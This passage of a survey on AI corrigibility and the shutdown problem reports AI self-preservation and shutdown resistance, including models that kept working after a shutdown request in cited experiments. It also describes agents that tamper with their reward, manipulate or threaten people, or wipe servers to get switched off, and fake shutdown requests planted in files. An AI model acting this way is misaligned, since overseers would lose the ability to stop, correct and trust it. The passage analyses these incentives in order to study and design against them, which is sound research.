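The paper proves that no single reward can meet all five requirements in problems where the agent can both tamper with its reward and reach disasters that the reward wrongly favours. In these problems, tampering replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine one. Nayebi presents separate utilities as the way to avoid this limitation.

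Nayebi's agent adds the five utilities together, and a weighted sum is still a single reward. In the 2026 version, he responds that the gaps between the weights make the four safety utilities dominate the task utility. In his workshop talk, he criticised older proposals because an unrestricted task reward can outweigh any finite penalty. His cap on the task utility prevents this. Both points hold within one round, but the cap applies to each round separately, and tampering brings reward in all later rounds.

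With the example's weights, an agent that behaves perfectly earns at most 17 per round. Suppose an agent that tampers loses every safety utility in that round, for a total of −29, but then earns 35 in every later round. With d = 0.9, tampering is worth −29 + 9 × 35 = 286 and perfect behaviour is worth at most 170, so the agent tampers. With d = 0.05 it doesn't, because the later rewards count for too little.

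The paper's impossibility result therefore still applies to the design. The design can work in problems that the result doesn't cover, such as the single-step game, where the agent can't tamper with its reward. A true lexical utility would avoid the addition, but the robot would again never stop testing its receiver.

### Does silence count as truthful?

Under Nayebi's definition, an agent that says nothing gets the full score for truthfulness because it has said nothing false. The single-step proof relies on this to let the agent replace a lie with an empty message. One example in the July 2025 appendix contradicts the definition. In it, an agent that silently disables the switch is said to violate truthfulness because it provides no truthful information. That agent violates other requirements anyway, so the proof doesn't depend on this example.

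The truthfulness utility therefore stops the agent from lying but doesn't give it a reason to warn anyone. That reason usually comes from the task. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, shutdown is worth 0, and only the agent knows the plan's value. If the agent says nothing, the expected value is 0 whether the person approves the plan or chooses shutdown. Telling her the plan's value raises the expected value to 0.5, because she then approves the plan only if it is good, so the agent tells her.

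This changes if a warning counts as impact. In the 2026 version's explanation, the agent receives a penalty for any change it causes in the chance that somebody presses the switch, which would include a change caused by an honest warning. But the accompanying formula measures only whether somebody could press it, and a warning doesn't affect that. If designers follow the explanation, even the smallest counted impact carries a penalty of 2.5, more than the agent could ever gain from the task, so it keeps quiet about the bad plan.

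True statements can also mislead. Nayebi replies that the low-impact utility blocks misleading statements that lead people towards irreversible outcomes. This reply doesn't cover statements that lead to reversible harm, and it holds only if the designers' chosen objectives measure the harm.

A further difficulty is that the agent may not know whether a sentence is true. Its score depends on the actual situation, part of which it can't see. Imagine that it is 95% sure a backup has finished, and that the person will approve a plan worth 1 only if it tells her so. Its options are:

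- Say nothing: 10 for waiting + 6 for truthfulness + 0 for the task = 16.
- Say the backup has finished: 10 + 6 × (0.95 − 0.05) + 1 = 16.4.

Under the best policy, the agent makes the statement even though it is false one time in twenty. According to the theorem, every message is true, but the proof replaces false sentences on the assumption that the agent can always identify them. An agent could avoid the problem by reporting only what its own sensors show. Reporting a likely fact as certain is a fairly ordinary mistake, but it matters here because how vigilant the person is depends on what she has been told.

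### Checking an agent after somebody has altered it

All these guarantees assume that the agent still has the five utilities. Nayebi proves that if an attacker has overwritten them, no general test can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the altered agent is safe over unlimited time. He shows how to turn any computer program into an agent that misbehaves only if the program eventually stops. A perfect safety test could then be used to determine whether any program ever stops, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. The result holds even if the test uses records from current oversight methods, such as debates between AI systems.

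Testing an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible. The verifier runs the agent in a simulator many times and counts the violations, and can add noise to keep private data from leaking. However, the procedure in the July 2025 appendix is less strict than the result it supports. The result concerns agents with no chance of a violation within those steps, but the procedure passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below one in four, so an agent that misbehaves in 10% of runs would usually pass. More runs and a lower threshold would catch that agent, although no number of runs can distinguish a very small chance of violation from zero. Nayebi recommends repeating such audits.

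### What it costs to ask every time

Under the theorem, the agent waits for approval before every action whenever it can. If a job takes 500 actions and each answer takes 20 seconds, the person spends nearly three hours answering. The model treats waiting as instant and doesn't count the demand on the person's attention. Including both in the task utility wouldn't change the agent's behaviour, because the task can lose only 2 points in the example. The agent would ask even if the delay ruined the job. For example, an agent that detected a gas leak would ask before closing the valve.

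Frequent requests could also undermine the welfare result. A person who answers hundreds of requests a day may start approving them without reading, like the overseer in Nayebi's example who always says yes. The agent would remain corrigible, but the guarantee that the person benefits holds only if they are vigilant.

The agent could ask less often by requesting approval for longer plans. But in this game the person can switch it off only while it waits for her answer. If she approves eight hours of work at once, she can't switch it off until the eight hours are over. Designers could add a switch that works at any time, but the theorem doesn't cover what the agent would do about such a switch while working.

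Under the low-impact utility, the agent prefers a useless plan with no counted impact to a useful one with some, because the penalty for any counted impact outweighs everything the task can offer. If the designers list many objectives, this could exclude most real work, since constructing a building, for example, changes a great deal. If they list only a few, such as the switch and the agent's own values, the agent can work freely but the protection covers little else. When the smallest possible penalty is very small, Nayebi suggests rounding every impact up to a fixed step, which keeps the weights manageable but makes trivial effects count as much as moderate ones. He also suggests ignoring impacts below a threshold. That would allow more work, but the penalty for an impact just above the threshold would then be close to zero, and the task could outweigh it.

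Hudson argues in *Corrigibility Transformation* that earlier work had not produced goals that were both corrigible and competitive with ordinary goals. *The Oversight Game* treats the balance between an agent's safety and its autonomy as something the person and the agent can learn together.

A designer could also exempt routine actions from approval. Uncertainty about the goal would help here, because an agent that asked only when unsure wouldn't interrupt the person 500 times about routine steps. But an exemption based on the agent's own confidence would bring back the problem of overconfidence.

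## Will an agent with a stake in shutdown manipulate people?

An agent that has to ask a person before it acts can try to influence the answer. An agent that wants people to switch it off has a similar reason to influence them, and Soares and colleagues treat this as an argument against building one. If the agent can't reach its own shutdown button, it gains from anything that makes somebody press it. It could persuade people honestly, or deceive them by faking the signs of a fault. It could also threaten harm, or cause harm so that nobody doubts it should be switched off.

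### Why damage can be easier than work

Several readers of the forum draft of Goldstein and Robinson's paper thought harm was the most worrying of these methods. One pointed out that failing catastrophically is much easier than most of the tasks people would want an advanced agent to do.

Suppose an agent wants to be shut down, and people promise to shut it down once it solves a hard research problem. It has a 30% chance of solving the problem, and if it does, there is a 95% chance that they keep their promise, so working gives it a 28.5% chance of shutdown. If it wipes the company's servers instead, there is a 99% chance that somebody switches it off, so it wipes the servers. If the task were so easy that working gave it a 99.8% chance of shutdown, it would do the work. The incentive to do damage is therefore strongest for the difficult tasks that justify building a capable agent.

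The same reader saw no good reason for such an agent to limit itself to threats, as long as it could do still more harm if people left it running. Another replied that any agent whose goal depends on what people do might use extortion. In response, the first reader compared two agents that threaten to blow up a building, one to get money for a staple factory and the other to get itself switched off. The threat is risky for the staple maker because people can respond by switching it off, which stops it from making staples. Switching off the other agent gives it what it demanded. People also have more reason to accept the second agent's terms, because once it is off it can't make further threats.

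The second reader suggested that people should commit to giving in immediately to any plausible threat from a shutdown-seeking agent. This would avoid the explosion, but threats would become the agent's easiest way to get shut down, so it would have little reason to work.

### "Only" a shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson don't think manipulation is a decisive objection. They argue that if the agent succeeds in manipulating people, the only result is that it shuts down, and people can start again with another agent. They add that the shutdown goal still works as a tripwire in this case.

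This reply is fairly good if the agent uses nothing worse than persuasion, since people then lose only some work and perhaps come to believe something false. It doesn't address the case of the wiped servers, because the damage remains after the agent is off. The false belief can also matter, because a tripwire is informative only if developers know what set it off. If an agent gets itself shut down by faking a hardware fault, developers may replace the hardware and learn nothing about the agent's skill at deception.

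Restarting with a new agent also repeats the risk. If each new agent has a 5% chance of doing serious harm to get itself switched off, the chance that at least one of twenty does so is 64%. The methods may also become more harmful, because developers who have been fooled by a fake fault will check the next report more carefully, and the next agent may have to cause a real one. Conitzer thinks a restart could make sense if developers first study what happened and learn something that makes them comfortable proceeding. But if they only make shutdown harder to obtain, agents will be left with the harmful methods once the mild ones stop working.

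Goldstein and Robinson's draft offers a remedy in a footnote. Designers could build two shutdown buttons, one for a "happy" shutdown that the agent wants and one for a "sad" shutdown that it wants to avoid. People could then threaten a manipulative agent with the sad one. How well this works depends on the value of a sad shutdown. Suppose a happy shutdown is worth 1 to the agent and staying on is worth 0:

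- If a sad shutdown is worth −1, the agent won't provoke one, but it has a reason to keep people from the sad button. The original shutdown problem returns just when people want to stop a misbehaving agent.
- If a sad shutdown is worth 0.2, the agent accepts it. In the research example, it prefers working, worth 0.285, to wiping the servers, worth about 0.2. Once its chance of solving the problem falls to 10%, it wipes them.
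- If a sad shutdown is worth exactly 0, the agent has no reason to provoke or resist it, but any small change in the values gives it one.

People would also have to refuse to press the happy button under threat, even when pressing it would prevent the harm.

### The safety tax

Goldstein and Robinson also see manipulation as a safety tax, because people lose an agent's work when it talks them into switching it off. To avoid this, they propose testing the development process with shutdown-seeking agents and then releasing agents with other goals, such as making paperclips. They argue that this gives people many chances instead of one to build advanced AI.

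The plan protects users by exposing the developers to the manipulation instead, and the developers control the button and judge the test results. The tested agents also differ from the released ones in the property that most needs testing, which is whether they resist shutdown. A shutdown-seeking agent will easily pass that test, but an agent that wants to make paperclips has a reason to resist. Experience with the earlier agents could show whether the computer security works and whether training reliably produces the intended goal. It couldn't show that the released agents will let people switch them off, so they would need another design to ensure that they do.

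Thorstad uses the idea of a safety tax to criticize a different design, the agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to choose the length of their lives at random. If a short life yielded 1 coin and a long one 100, an ordinary agent would collect 100 and the trained agent would average 50.5. Thorstad compares the trained agent to a man who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that paying affects whether he goes. He agrees that some safety taxes are worth accepting, for example to protect privacy, but worries that designers who overestimate resistance to shutdown will accept too large a tax to prevent it.

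### An exit that a manipulator could reach

Conitzer leaves the incentive to manipulate people in place, but wants any agent capable of dangerous manipulation to have an easier way to shut down. He describes two ways to arrange this.

One option is a public website that opens the barrier around the off switch as soon as the agent gets one person to visit it. The designers tell the agent about the site. Conitzer suggests that an agent able to manipulate people dangerously could surely get one of them to open a web page. The other option is a set of puzzles about what people think and want, which open the barrier when the agent solves them. Solving these puzzles must be easier than manipulating the agent's users.

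The website has an advantage over the puzzles because it gives the agent something harmless to persuade people to do. However, the agent may not need to manipulate anyone to get a visit. Suppose it has 100,000 conversations a day and politely asks each user to open the page. If one user in 10,000 agrees, it gets ten visits a day. The designers could block the address from its messages, but the agent might then become able to manipulate people in other ways before it was skilled enough to get around the block.

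The four assumptions of Conitzer's theorem all apply here. The assumption that the exit is easier to reach than any dangerous manipulation is especially doubtful, because threats and damage don't require much understanding of people. An agent that fails every puzzle could still delete customers' files until somebody switches it off. To cover this case, the barrier would have to open for any agent able to do noticeable damage, which could include most useful agents.

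Cutting the agent off from people while it runs doesn't fully solve the problem either. Conitzer considers a sealed system that developers switch off before they read any of its work. The agent might still write something to trick them into restarting it outside the sandbox. This seems pointless for an agent that only wants to be off, but it might think there was some chance people were already looking.

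### May an agent ask to be stopped?

Some ways of causing a shutdown are welcome. An agent that discovers its plan would poison a river could tell people and ask them to shut it down. Soares and colleagues' ban on causing the shutdown command, read strictly, would forbid this too.

Thorstad removes the ban on encouraging shutdown from his version of the shutdown problem. He also replaces the button with any kind of request, and limits the requirements to specified circumstances because different situations may call for different behaviour. He is concerned with situations in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. In these situations, the agent must shut down when somebody asks, must not try to prevent the request, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. He sees no reason to assume that encouraging a shutdown would be undesirable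 there.

The change also fits the rest of his argument. He expects that an urgent request to shut down would convince many agents that continuing risks disaster, so they would come to prefer being off. Thornley's First Theorem implies that such an agent would press its own shutdown button if it could. It would then fail under the strict ban, even though people had just asked it to shut down.

But Thorstad also sets aside, as outside the scope of his paper, Soares and colleagues' separate requirement that agents not manipulate or deceive their programmers. His conditions therefore allow a false alarm as well as a true one. The competence requirement rules out an agent that always gets itself switched off instead of working, but it doesn't clearly rule out one that lies or makes threats in an emergency.

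Thornley keeps the ban in his statement of the problem, and his theorems give a reason for it. They suggest that agents will often try to get the shutdown button pressed even when they must sacrifice something to do so, and an agent that gives up work to be switched off is less useful. Another advantage of the ban is that it applies whatever the agent believes. If an agent may cause its own shutdown whenever it expects a catastrophe, people have to rely on its judgement about catastrophes. An agent with an unfounded fear about a vaccine programme could then sabotage the programme to get itself stopped.

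A narrower ban, covering only attempts to raise the chance of a shutdown through deception, threats or damage, would meet Thorstad's objection. The agent could still raise that chance by giving people accurate information, such as the warning about the river. This ban would work less well for an agent that already wanted to be off, because such an agent could report every fault in its plan and none of the benefits. A wiki article on Armstrong's method of utility indifference describes the general difficulty of making an agent's utility depend on a fact without giving the agent an incentive to manipulate that fact.

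### An obedient agent can still influence the command

An agent that always obeys may still prefer one command to another. Holtman showed this in a simulation of an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps. At each step it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. If the agent doesn't try to influence people, they press a button after six steps to stop petrol car production, and each petrol car built after that is worth −2. The agent obeys and switches to electric cars.

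The agent can also build nine petrol cars in a step and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Each step of delay is worth 10 × 2 − 10 × 1 = 10 to the agent, ignoring the lower weight it gives to later rewards. If one round of lobbying delays the press by 0.6 steps, the agent gains about 6 and gives up one car worth 2, so it lobbies for a later press.

Holtman then varied the value of electric cars built after the button press. The agent lobbied for a later press when they were worth 1.5 or less and for an earlier one when they were worth 2.5 or more. Of the seven values he tried, the agent stopped lobbying only when the value was 2, because the factory then earned the same before and after the press. The simulated agent predicts the future perfectly, so the result shows its incentives but not how often a real system would lobby.

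The lexical design of Benavoli and colleagues has a similar weakness, because their model takes the person's command as given. They acknowledge that their model leaves out time, and that an agent might accept a worse outcome now so that it can manipulate the button later.

The paper doesn't work out what happens if the robot can influence the command, but its utility function implies the answer. Obeying a command to keep running and obeying a command to shut down earn the same score on the upper layer. That layer therefore gives a robot that will obey either command no reason to prefer one, so task utility decides whether it tries to influence the person giving the command.

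Suppose a robot has five tasks left, each worth 5 units of utility. If its operator lets it run, it completes all five, for a total of 25. If she orders a shutdown, it completes only one. The chance that she orders a shutdown is 40%, but the robot can spend time reassuring her, which reduces its task utility by 2 and lowers that chance to 10%.

| Robot's choice | Upper layer | Expected task utility |
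|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 1 | 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 5 = 17 |
| Reassure her | 1 | 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 5 − 2 = 21 |

The robot reassures her, whether or not she has good reason to worry. A finite bonus for obedience wouldn't change this, since the robot would get the bonus in both rows. The robot would have the opposite incentive if shutdown led to a better result on the task, for instance if a more skilled colleague took over. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the robot can pair any act with being on or off, so shutdown itself doesn't worsen the result. But a real robot usually can't finish its work once it is off, which gives it an incentive to keep people from pressing the button.

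Uncertainty about the person's preferences can remove this incentive. Suppose the robot expects her to order a shutdown only when the four remaining tasks are harmful, with a value of −5 each. Talking her out of it would leave the robot with 5 − 20 = −15 instead of 5. Reassuring her would be worth 0.6 × 25 + 0.3 × (−15) + 0.1 × 5 − 2 = 9, which is less than the 17 it gets by leaving her alone. So an agent that trusts her judgement has a reason not to interfere with it, even though the upper layer gives it none. An overconfident agent loses this reason, as it loses its reason to wait in the off-switch game.

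The upper layer can also make matters worse if obedience is not certain. Suppose the robot always obeys a command to keep running but has a 0.1% chance of failing to shut down when told to. Leaving her alone now scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.999 = 0.9996 on the upper layer, and reassuring her scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.9999. Because obedience has strict priority, the robot has an overriding reason to prevent anyone from telling it to shut down. It will reassure her however much this harms its work, even if it trusts her judgement completely.

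Changing the scores would only change which command the robot pushes her toward. Suppose obeying a shutdown command were worth 10 and obeying a command to keep running were worth 1. Leaving her alone, with a 40% chance of a shutdown command, would score 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6. Provoking her until that chance reached 90% would score 9.1, so the robot would provoke her however much its work suffered. A designer could instead add a rule against influencing the command, but the rule would have to distinguish manipulation from an honest warning.

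Nayebi argues in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that truthfulness removes his agent's incentive to give a person false reasons to press the switch. But over many rounds, the agent can keep earning its reward for asking only while it stays on, so it also has a reason to win that person's approval.

The table lists the direction in which each design pushes an agent that can influence people, and what could limit the incentive.

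| Design | Direction of manipulation | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the goal alone | Away from shutdown, if the agent is overconfident | Trust in the person's judgement |
| Fixed reward for being off | Towards shutdown if the reward is too high, away from it if too low | A reward close to the value of staying on |
| Utility indifference | Towards shutdown after bad news, away from it after good news | Counterfactual reasoning about the news |
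| Hudson's transformed goal | Neither, under the conditions of his proof | Accurate predictions, and some downside to blocking updates |
| Shutdown as the only goal | Towards shutdown | Easy tasks and a believable promise |
| Shutdown first, work second | Towards shutdown, at any cost to the work | An exit that is easier to reach than manipulating people |
| Strict priority for the command, with equal scores | Usually away from shutdown | Trust in the person's judgement, if obedience is certain |
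| Strict priority, with a higher score for obeying shutdown | Towards shutdown, at any cost to the work | Keeping the command beyond the agent's influence |
| Nayebi's five utilities | Towards approval | The truthfulness rule, although silence also satisfies it |

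## Can such a preference be trained into a real system?

All of these incentives depend on the agent maximising exactly the utility its designers wrote down. Developers don't build current AI systems that way. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, a program scores the results with a reward, and a training algorithm makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The designers may choose the wrong reward, and even with the right one, the agent may learn a different goal.

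### Rewarding an agent for being off

Goldstein and Robinson think it would be easier to train an agent to seek shutdown than to give it most other safe goals. They give two examples of how a reward can go wrong. In one, an agent that was supposed to stack Lego blocks was rewarded for the height of the second block's underside, so it flipped the block over instead of stacking it. In the other, an agent that was supposed to pick up a simulated ball learned to hold its hand in front of the ball so that people thought it had grasped the ball.

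Shutdown is easier to train as a goal than these are, and much easier than a goal such as human flourishing, which nobody knows how to define. Software outside the agent can check whether a process has stopped, so the reward doesn't depend on a person's judgment. Goldstein and Robinson suggest putting a shutdown button in the training environment and giving the agent a large reward each time it presses the button.

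Their own counterexample, an agent that disconnects the button so that it can keep pressing it, shows the weakness of this suggestion. The agent is rewarded for pressing the button, so it earns the reward even when the button is disconnected. Shutdown could instead be defined as computing use below a threshold, but the reward would then depend on measuring that use, and an agent that moved its work to an unmonitored computer would collect the reward and keep running.

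The threshold also has to be low enough to exclude a "slow shutdown", which Goldstein and Robinson suggest as a response to manipulation. A slow shutdown leaves the agent almost off, with too little computing power to keep manipulating people or to hasten its shutdown. If the threshold were above that level, the slow shutdown would count as a success for the agent.

Another difficulty is that designers must restart the agent after each shutdown to continue training, so every shutdown it experiences is temporary. That experience is equally consistent with the goals of being off once, being off forever, and shutting down as often as possible. Goldstein and Robinson mention the last of these as a possible accident.

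Designers also want the agent to do its job in order to be shut down. If it gets a reward only at the end of a long job, it may almost never reach that reward by trial and error. Designers could add smaller rewards for progress, but the agent might then learn to value the work itself, and shutdown would no longer be its only goal.

Even so, Goldstein and Robinson have a fair point about utility indifference. They think their design's simple preference for being off would be considerably easier to train than the precise balance between task and shutdown that an indifferent agent needs. Conitzer's design, which puts shutdown first and work second, loses some of this advantage because its designers have to train two goals and the ranking between them.

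### When the right reward teaches the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent learns a goal that earns full reward in training but differs from the intended one in new situations. In Goldstein and Robinson's example, designers want an agent to make a thousand paperclips, but it might instead learn to make as many as possible. If it never has enough wire for more than a thousand during training, the two goals lead to the same behaviour, so any reward based on that behaviour will be the same for both.

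The same thing could happen with shutdown. Suppose designers reward an agent only when it is really off, and the button works every time in training. At least three goals would earn the full reward:

| Goal the agent learns | While the button works | If the button stops working |
|---|---|---|
| To be off | Presses the button | Looks for another way to shut down |
| To press the button | Presses the button | Keeps pressing and keeps running |
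| To lower the reading on the computing meter | Presses the button | May tamper with the meter |

Designers could add broken buttons and faulty meters to the training environment, which would rule out the second and third goals in those cases. But they can't include every case, so the result depends heavily on how well the agent generalises. Thorstad is more hopeful about generalisation than Krakovna and Kramar, but he agrees with Thornley's proposal to give agents plenty of experience with shutdown requests and catastrophic risks during training. Nayebi's error bounds have a stricter requirement, that the learned utilities be nearly right in every situation.

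Goldstein and Robinson's paper reports no experiment. Cullen and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can produce a chosen attitude to shutdown in a very simple world, a grid with a few coins and a button, although the attitude was neutrality, not a wish to be off. They measured neutrality with a formula that gives its highest score when every available length of life is equally likely. With two lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, and one that picks the longer life 90% of the time scores about 0.47. Their agents came close to the maximum. However, such a simple world leaves little room for an agent to learn the wrong goal, so we can infer little from the result about how the attitude would carry over to a more complicated system.

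### Preference data that leave out the command

Designs that rank the shutdown command above the task need an agent that prefers being off after one command and being on after the other. Benavoli and colleagues explain why an agent is unlikely to learn this preference from people's choices.

Suppose a robot learns from a record of 1,000 choices a person made between "on" and "off". In 900 cases, she had given a command to keep running and picked "on". In the other 100, she had given a command to shut down and picked "off". Her choices always matched her commands, but the record doesn't include the commands. It shows only that she picked "on" nine times out of ten, so the robot learns that being on is better and will try to prevent a shutdown. If the numbers were reversed, it would learn that being off is better and would shut itself down without being asked.

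The first error seems more likely in practice, because people usually want a working system to keep working. The missing commands could also give the robot less reason to defer to her, because it could explain the 100 choices of "off" only by concluding that she makes mistakes.

Including the commands helps only if the record has enough examples. A robot that has seen many shutdown commands during refunds but none during server repairs may obey the command during a refund and not during a repair. To meet all the requirements, it has to learn that the command matters in the same way in every task.

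Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend building in the upper layer and having the robot learn only the lower one. The designer writes the rule for obeying the command into the robot's utility function, and the robot learns from people's choices how much they value each task. Its mistakes about refunds then can't change how much it values obedience.

This is a sensible division for a robot that calculates the utility of each option and picks the highest. A language model has no obvious place for the upper layer. Its training usually relies on a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Developers could add a fixed rule about shutdown to the reward model, but the rule would only be part of the reward, and the language model could learn a different goal from it. They could also put the rule in a separate program that stops the model on command, like Carey's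 small shutdown module, but that wouldn't give the model a reason not to interfere with the program.

### An algorithm for ranked goals

Reinforcement learning can at least keep two rewards separate during training. The basic algorithm of Skalse and colleagues does this with a table of estimates, one for each goal, situation and action. Each estimate predicts how much reward the action will bring for that goal in the long run. If the first goal were to obey shutdown commands and the second were to do useful work, the training would go as follows:

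1. With a small probability, which shrinks over time, the agent picks an action at random so that it keeps learning about all of them.
2. Otherwise, it uses its tolerance to pick the action with the best estimate for work among those that are good enough for obedience.
3. It takes the action, observes the new situation and receives a separate reward for each goal.
4. It moves each estimate part of the way towards a new figure, which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. When it updates the estimate for work, it considers only next actions that are good enough for obedience.
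5. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

The restriction in the fourth step keeps the agent from valuing work it could do only by disobeying. Suppose the estimate for work is 5, the agent has just earned 1 for work, and its best obedient next action is worth 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the new figure is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. If the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward that figure, the estimate falls to 4.78. Without the restriction, a disobedient next action worth 10 would have given a figure of 10 and raised the estimate to 5.5. The agent would then have learned to seek situations in which disobeying is worth more than obeying.

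Skalse and colleagues tested versions that use neural networks in place of the table. One estimates the value of each action, as above, and two adjust the agent's choices directly. They ran every version ten times in each of three simulated environments, with safety as the first goal:

- **Balancing a pole on a cart.** All three versions learned to stay mostly inside the safe region. The value-based version also balanced the pole about as well as ordinary methods without a safety goal. The other two were more cautious and earned less.
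- **Crossing a grid with unsafe squares.** A random push moved the agent one time in ten. The value-based version was the safest of all the methods tested, but it earned no reward for reaching the goal. The other two earned the most and were about as safe as two of the competing methods.
- **Driving through a busy junction.** Every method had about as many collisions as an agent that acted at random, but all of them still got better at reaching the destination.

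Skalse and colleagues say their algorithms "fail gracefully" at the junction because they optimise the second goal when the first is too difficult. That may be a reasonable description for a car in a simulator, but for an agent whose first goal is to obey the shutdown command, it would mean getting better at its work without having learned to stop. The grid result shows the opposite failure. Skalse and colleagues don't explain it, but strict priority for safety would cause it if staying away from the goal were even slightly safer.

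Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, criticised the few existing approaches for practical faults, such as never reaching the goal, and proposed another algorithm. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, compared their method with that algorithm and with one of Skalse and colleagues'. They used a square map on which the agent had to do three things, in order of priority: stay inside the boundary, avoid an obstacle and reach a target.

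At each training step, Qiu and colleagues' method calculates how to change the agent's neural network to improve its performance on each goal. It then makes the change that it estimates will help the lowest-priority goal most without making any higher-priority goal worse. Some of the training is on the higher-priority goals alone. After a million steps, their agent achieved all three goals. Agents trained with the two earlier methods scored higher for reaching the target but failed to avoid the obstacle, because they had concentrated on the target early in training and did not correct this later.

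These results come from Qiu and colleagues' own comparison, and the older methods are sensitive to how their settings are tuned. Still, the failure is informative because designing those methods to rank the obstacle above the target didn't ensure that the trained agent followed that order.

Researchers also use such rankings for rules of conduct. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that first minimises its expected number of rule violations and considers its task reward last. Obeying a shutdown command could be the top rule in such a system, but if the command came up rarely, this would be harder to learn than avoiding an obstacle.

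### Priority stated in words

Developers usually tell a language model its priorities in writing. Schlatter and colleagues tested how well this works in an experiment with maths problems. They counted a model as resisting shutdown if it managed to answer further problems after learning that asking for the next one would shut it down.

Grok 4's resistance depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. Ranking shutdown above every other instruction nearly eliminated the resistance. A milder version, which said only to allow shutdown even if this interfered with the task, left the resistance rate at 67%, little better than a plain instruction to comply. Thorstad objects that the resistance is largely limited to this one model, and that the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

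Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a different explanation, based on a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran 1,000 trials of each version and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around first:

| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until partway through the task | 7% |
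| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown under the last three sets of instructions, in 500 trials of each. Thorstad treats the news about a replacement as a reason that helped the models comply. But the researchers added it to make shutdown more threatening, and the models already had the clear instruction, so this version doesn't show that giving a reason works by itself.

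The researchers conclude that the models were trying to finish the task and were uncertain which instruction took priority. In a third of the trials where Gemini failed to comply without a warning, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Gemini's uncertainty about what the person wanted didn't lead it to allow the shutdown. In the off-switch game, the robot learns from the person's decision to stop it, whereas Gemini's reasoning sometimes questioned whether the person had really made that decision.

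One reader of the post replied that the models had still followed the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, since they noticed that shutdown would prevent them from finishing. On this view, the clear instruction only outweighed that reasoning, and developers can't write such an instruction for every case. One of the researchers answered that a model could have this reason to avoid shutdown in a particular task without having a general drive to preserve itself. They disagree about future systems, but both accept that the models weighed shutdown against the task, which an agent that strictly prioritized one over the other would never do.

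A stated priority also doesn't guarantee compliance. Even with no failures in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%. Google DeepMind's team doesn't claim its wording would work elsewhere, and found that Schlatter and colleagues' clarified instructions worked less well than its own in the same environment. Most of the models Schlatter and colleagues tested resisted shutdown more when the instruction was moved from the user's message to the system prompt. The move should have made the instruction stronger if training had taught the models to rank the system prompt above the user's message.

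### Shutdown requests during ordinary work

A broader test, *ShutdownMod*, appeared in October 2026. It inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an AI agent at work and has a model respond. Researchers including Thornley tested seven models on two sets of programming and computer tasks and on recorded sessions with real developers. They used six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for 63,000 trials in total. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from the authorised operator.

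The models failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on the first set of tasks (SWE-bench Verified), 3.6% on the second (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4% in the developer sessions. The researchers also ran the task sets without the signature check, and separately hid fake shutdown requests in files and data that the models had to read. Stopping was the wrong response to a fake request. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

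| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

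These rates are much lower than the highest rates in the maths experiment, but the two tests measure different things. In *ShutdownMod*, the models respond to a recording and nothing carries out their commands on the benchmark tasks, so the test shows whether a model agrees to stop, not whether it would disable a switch. It also counts as failures some responses that may be mistakes. In the developer sessions, 18.5% of the failures came from models that agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

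Other failures look more like a trade-off between obeying the request and finishing the task. About 61% of the failures in the developer sessions came after the model had confirmed the request was genuine. In roughly a quarter, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. When one request warned that a budget was nearly used up and told the model to stop, Kimi K3 replied that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

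On SWE-bench Verified, the failure rate rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, and in more of the late failures the agent explained that the work was almost finished. An agent that gave the command strict priority would stop just as readily at either point. But Qwen's failures on Terminal-Bench 2 fell from 21.6% to 2.9% over the same span, mostly because it found fewer of the requests suspicious.

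The fake requests show why training a model simply to obey shutdown messages wouldn't be enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a genuine request, but it also stopped for most of the fakes, so anyone able to put text in a file could interrupt its work. Benavoli and colleagues' point about missing commands also applies here, because training data that record a command's words but not its sender would teach a model to treat genuine and fake requests alike.
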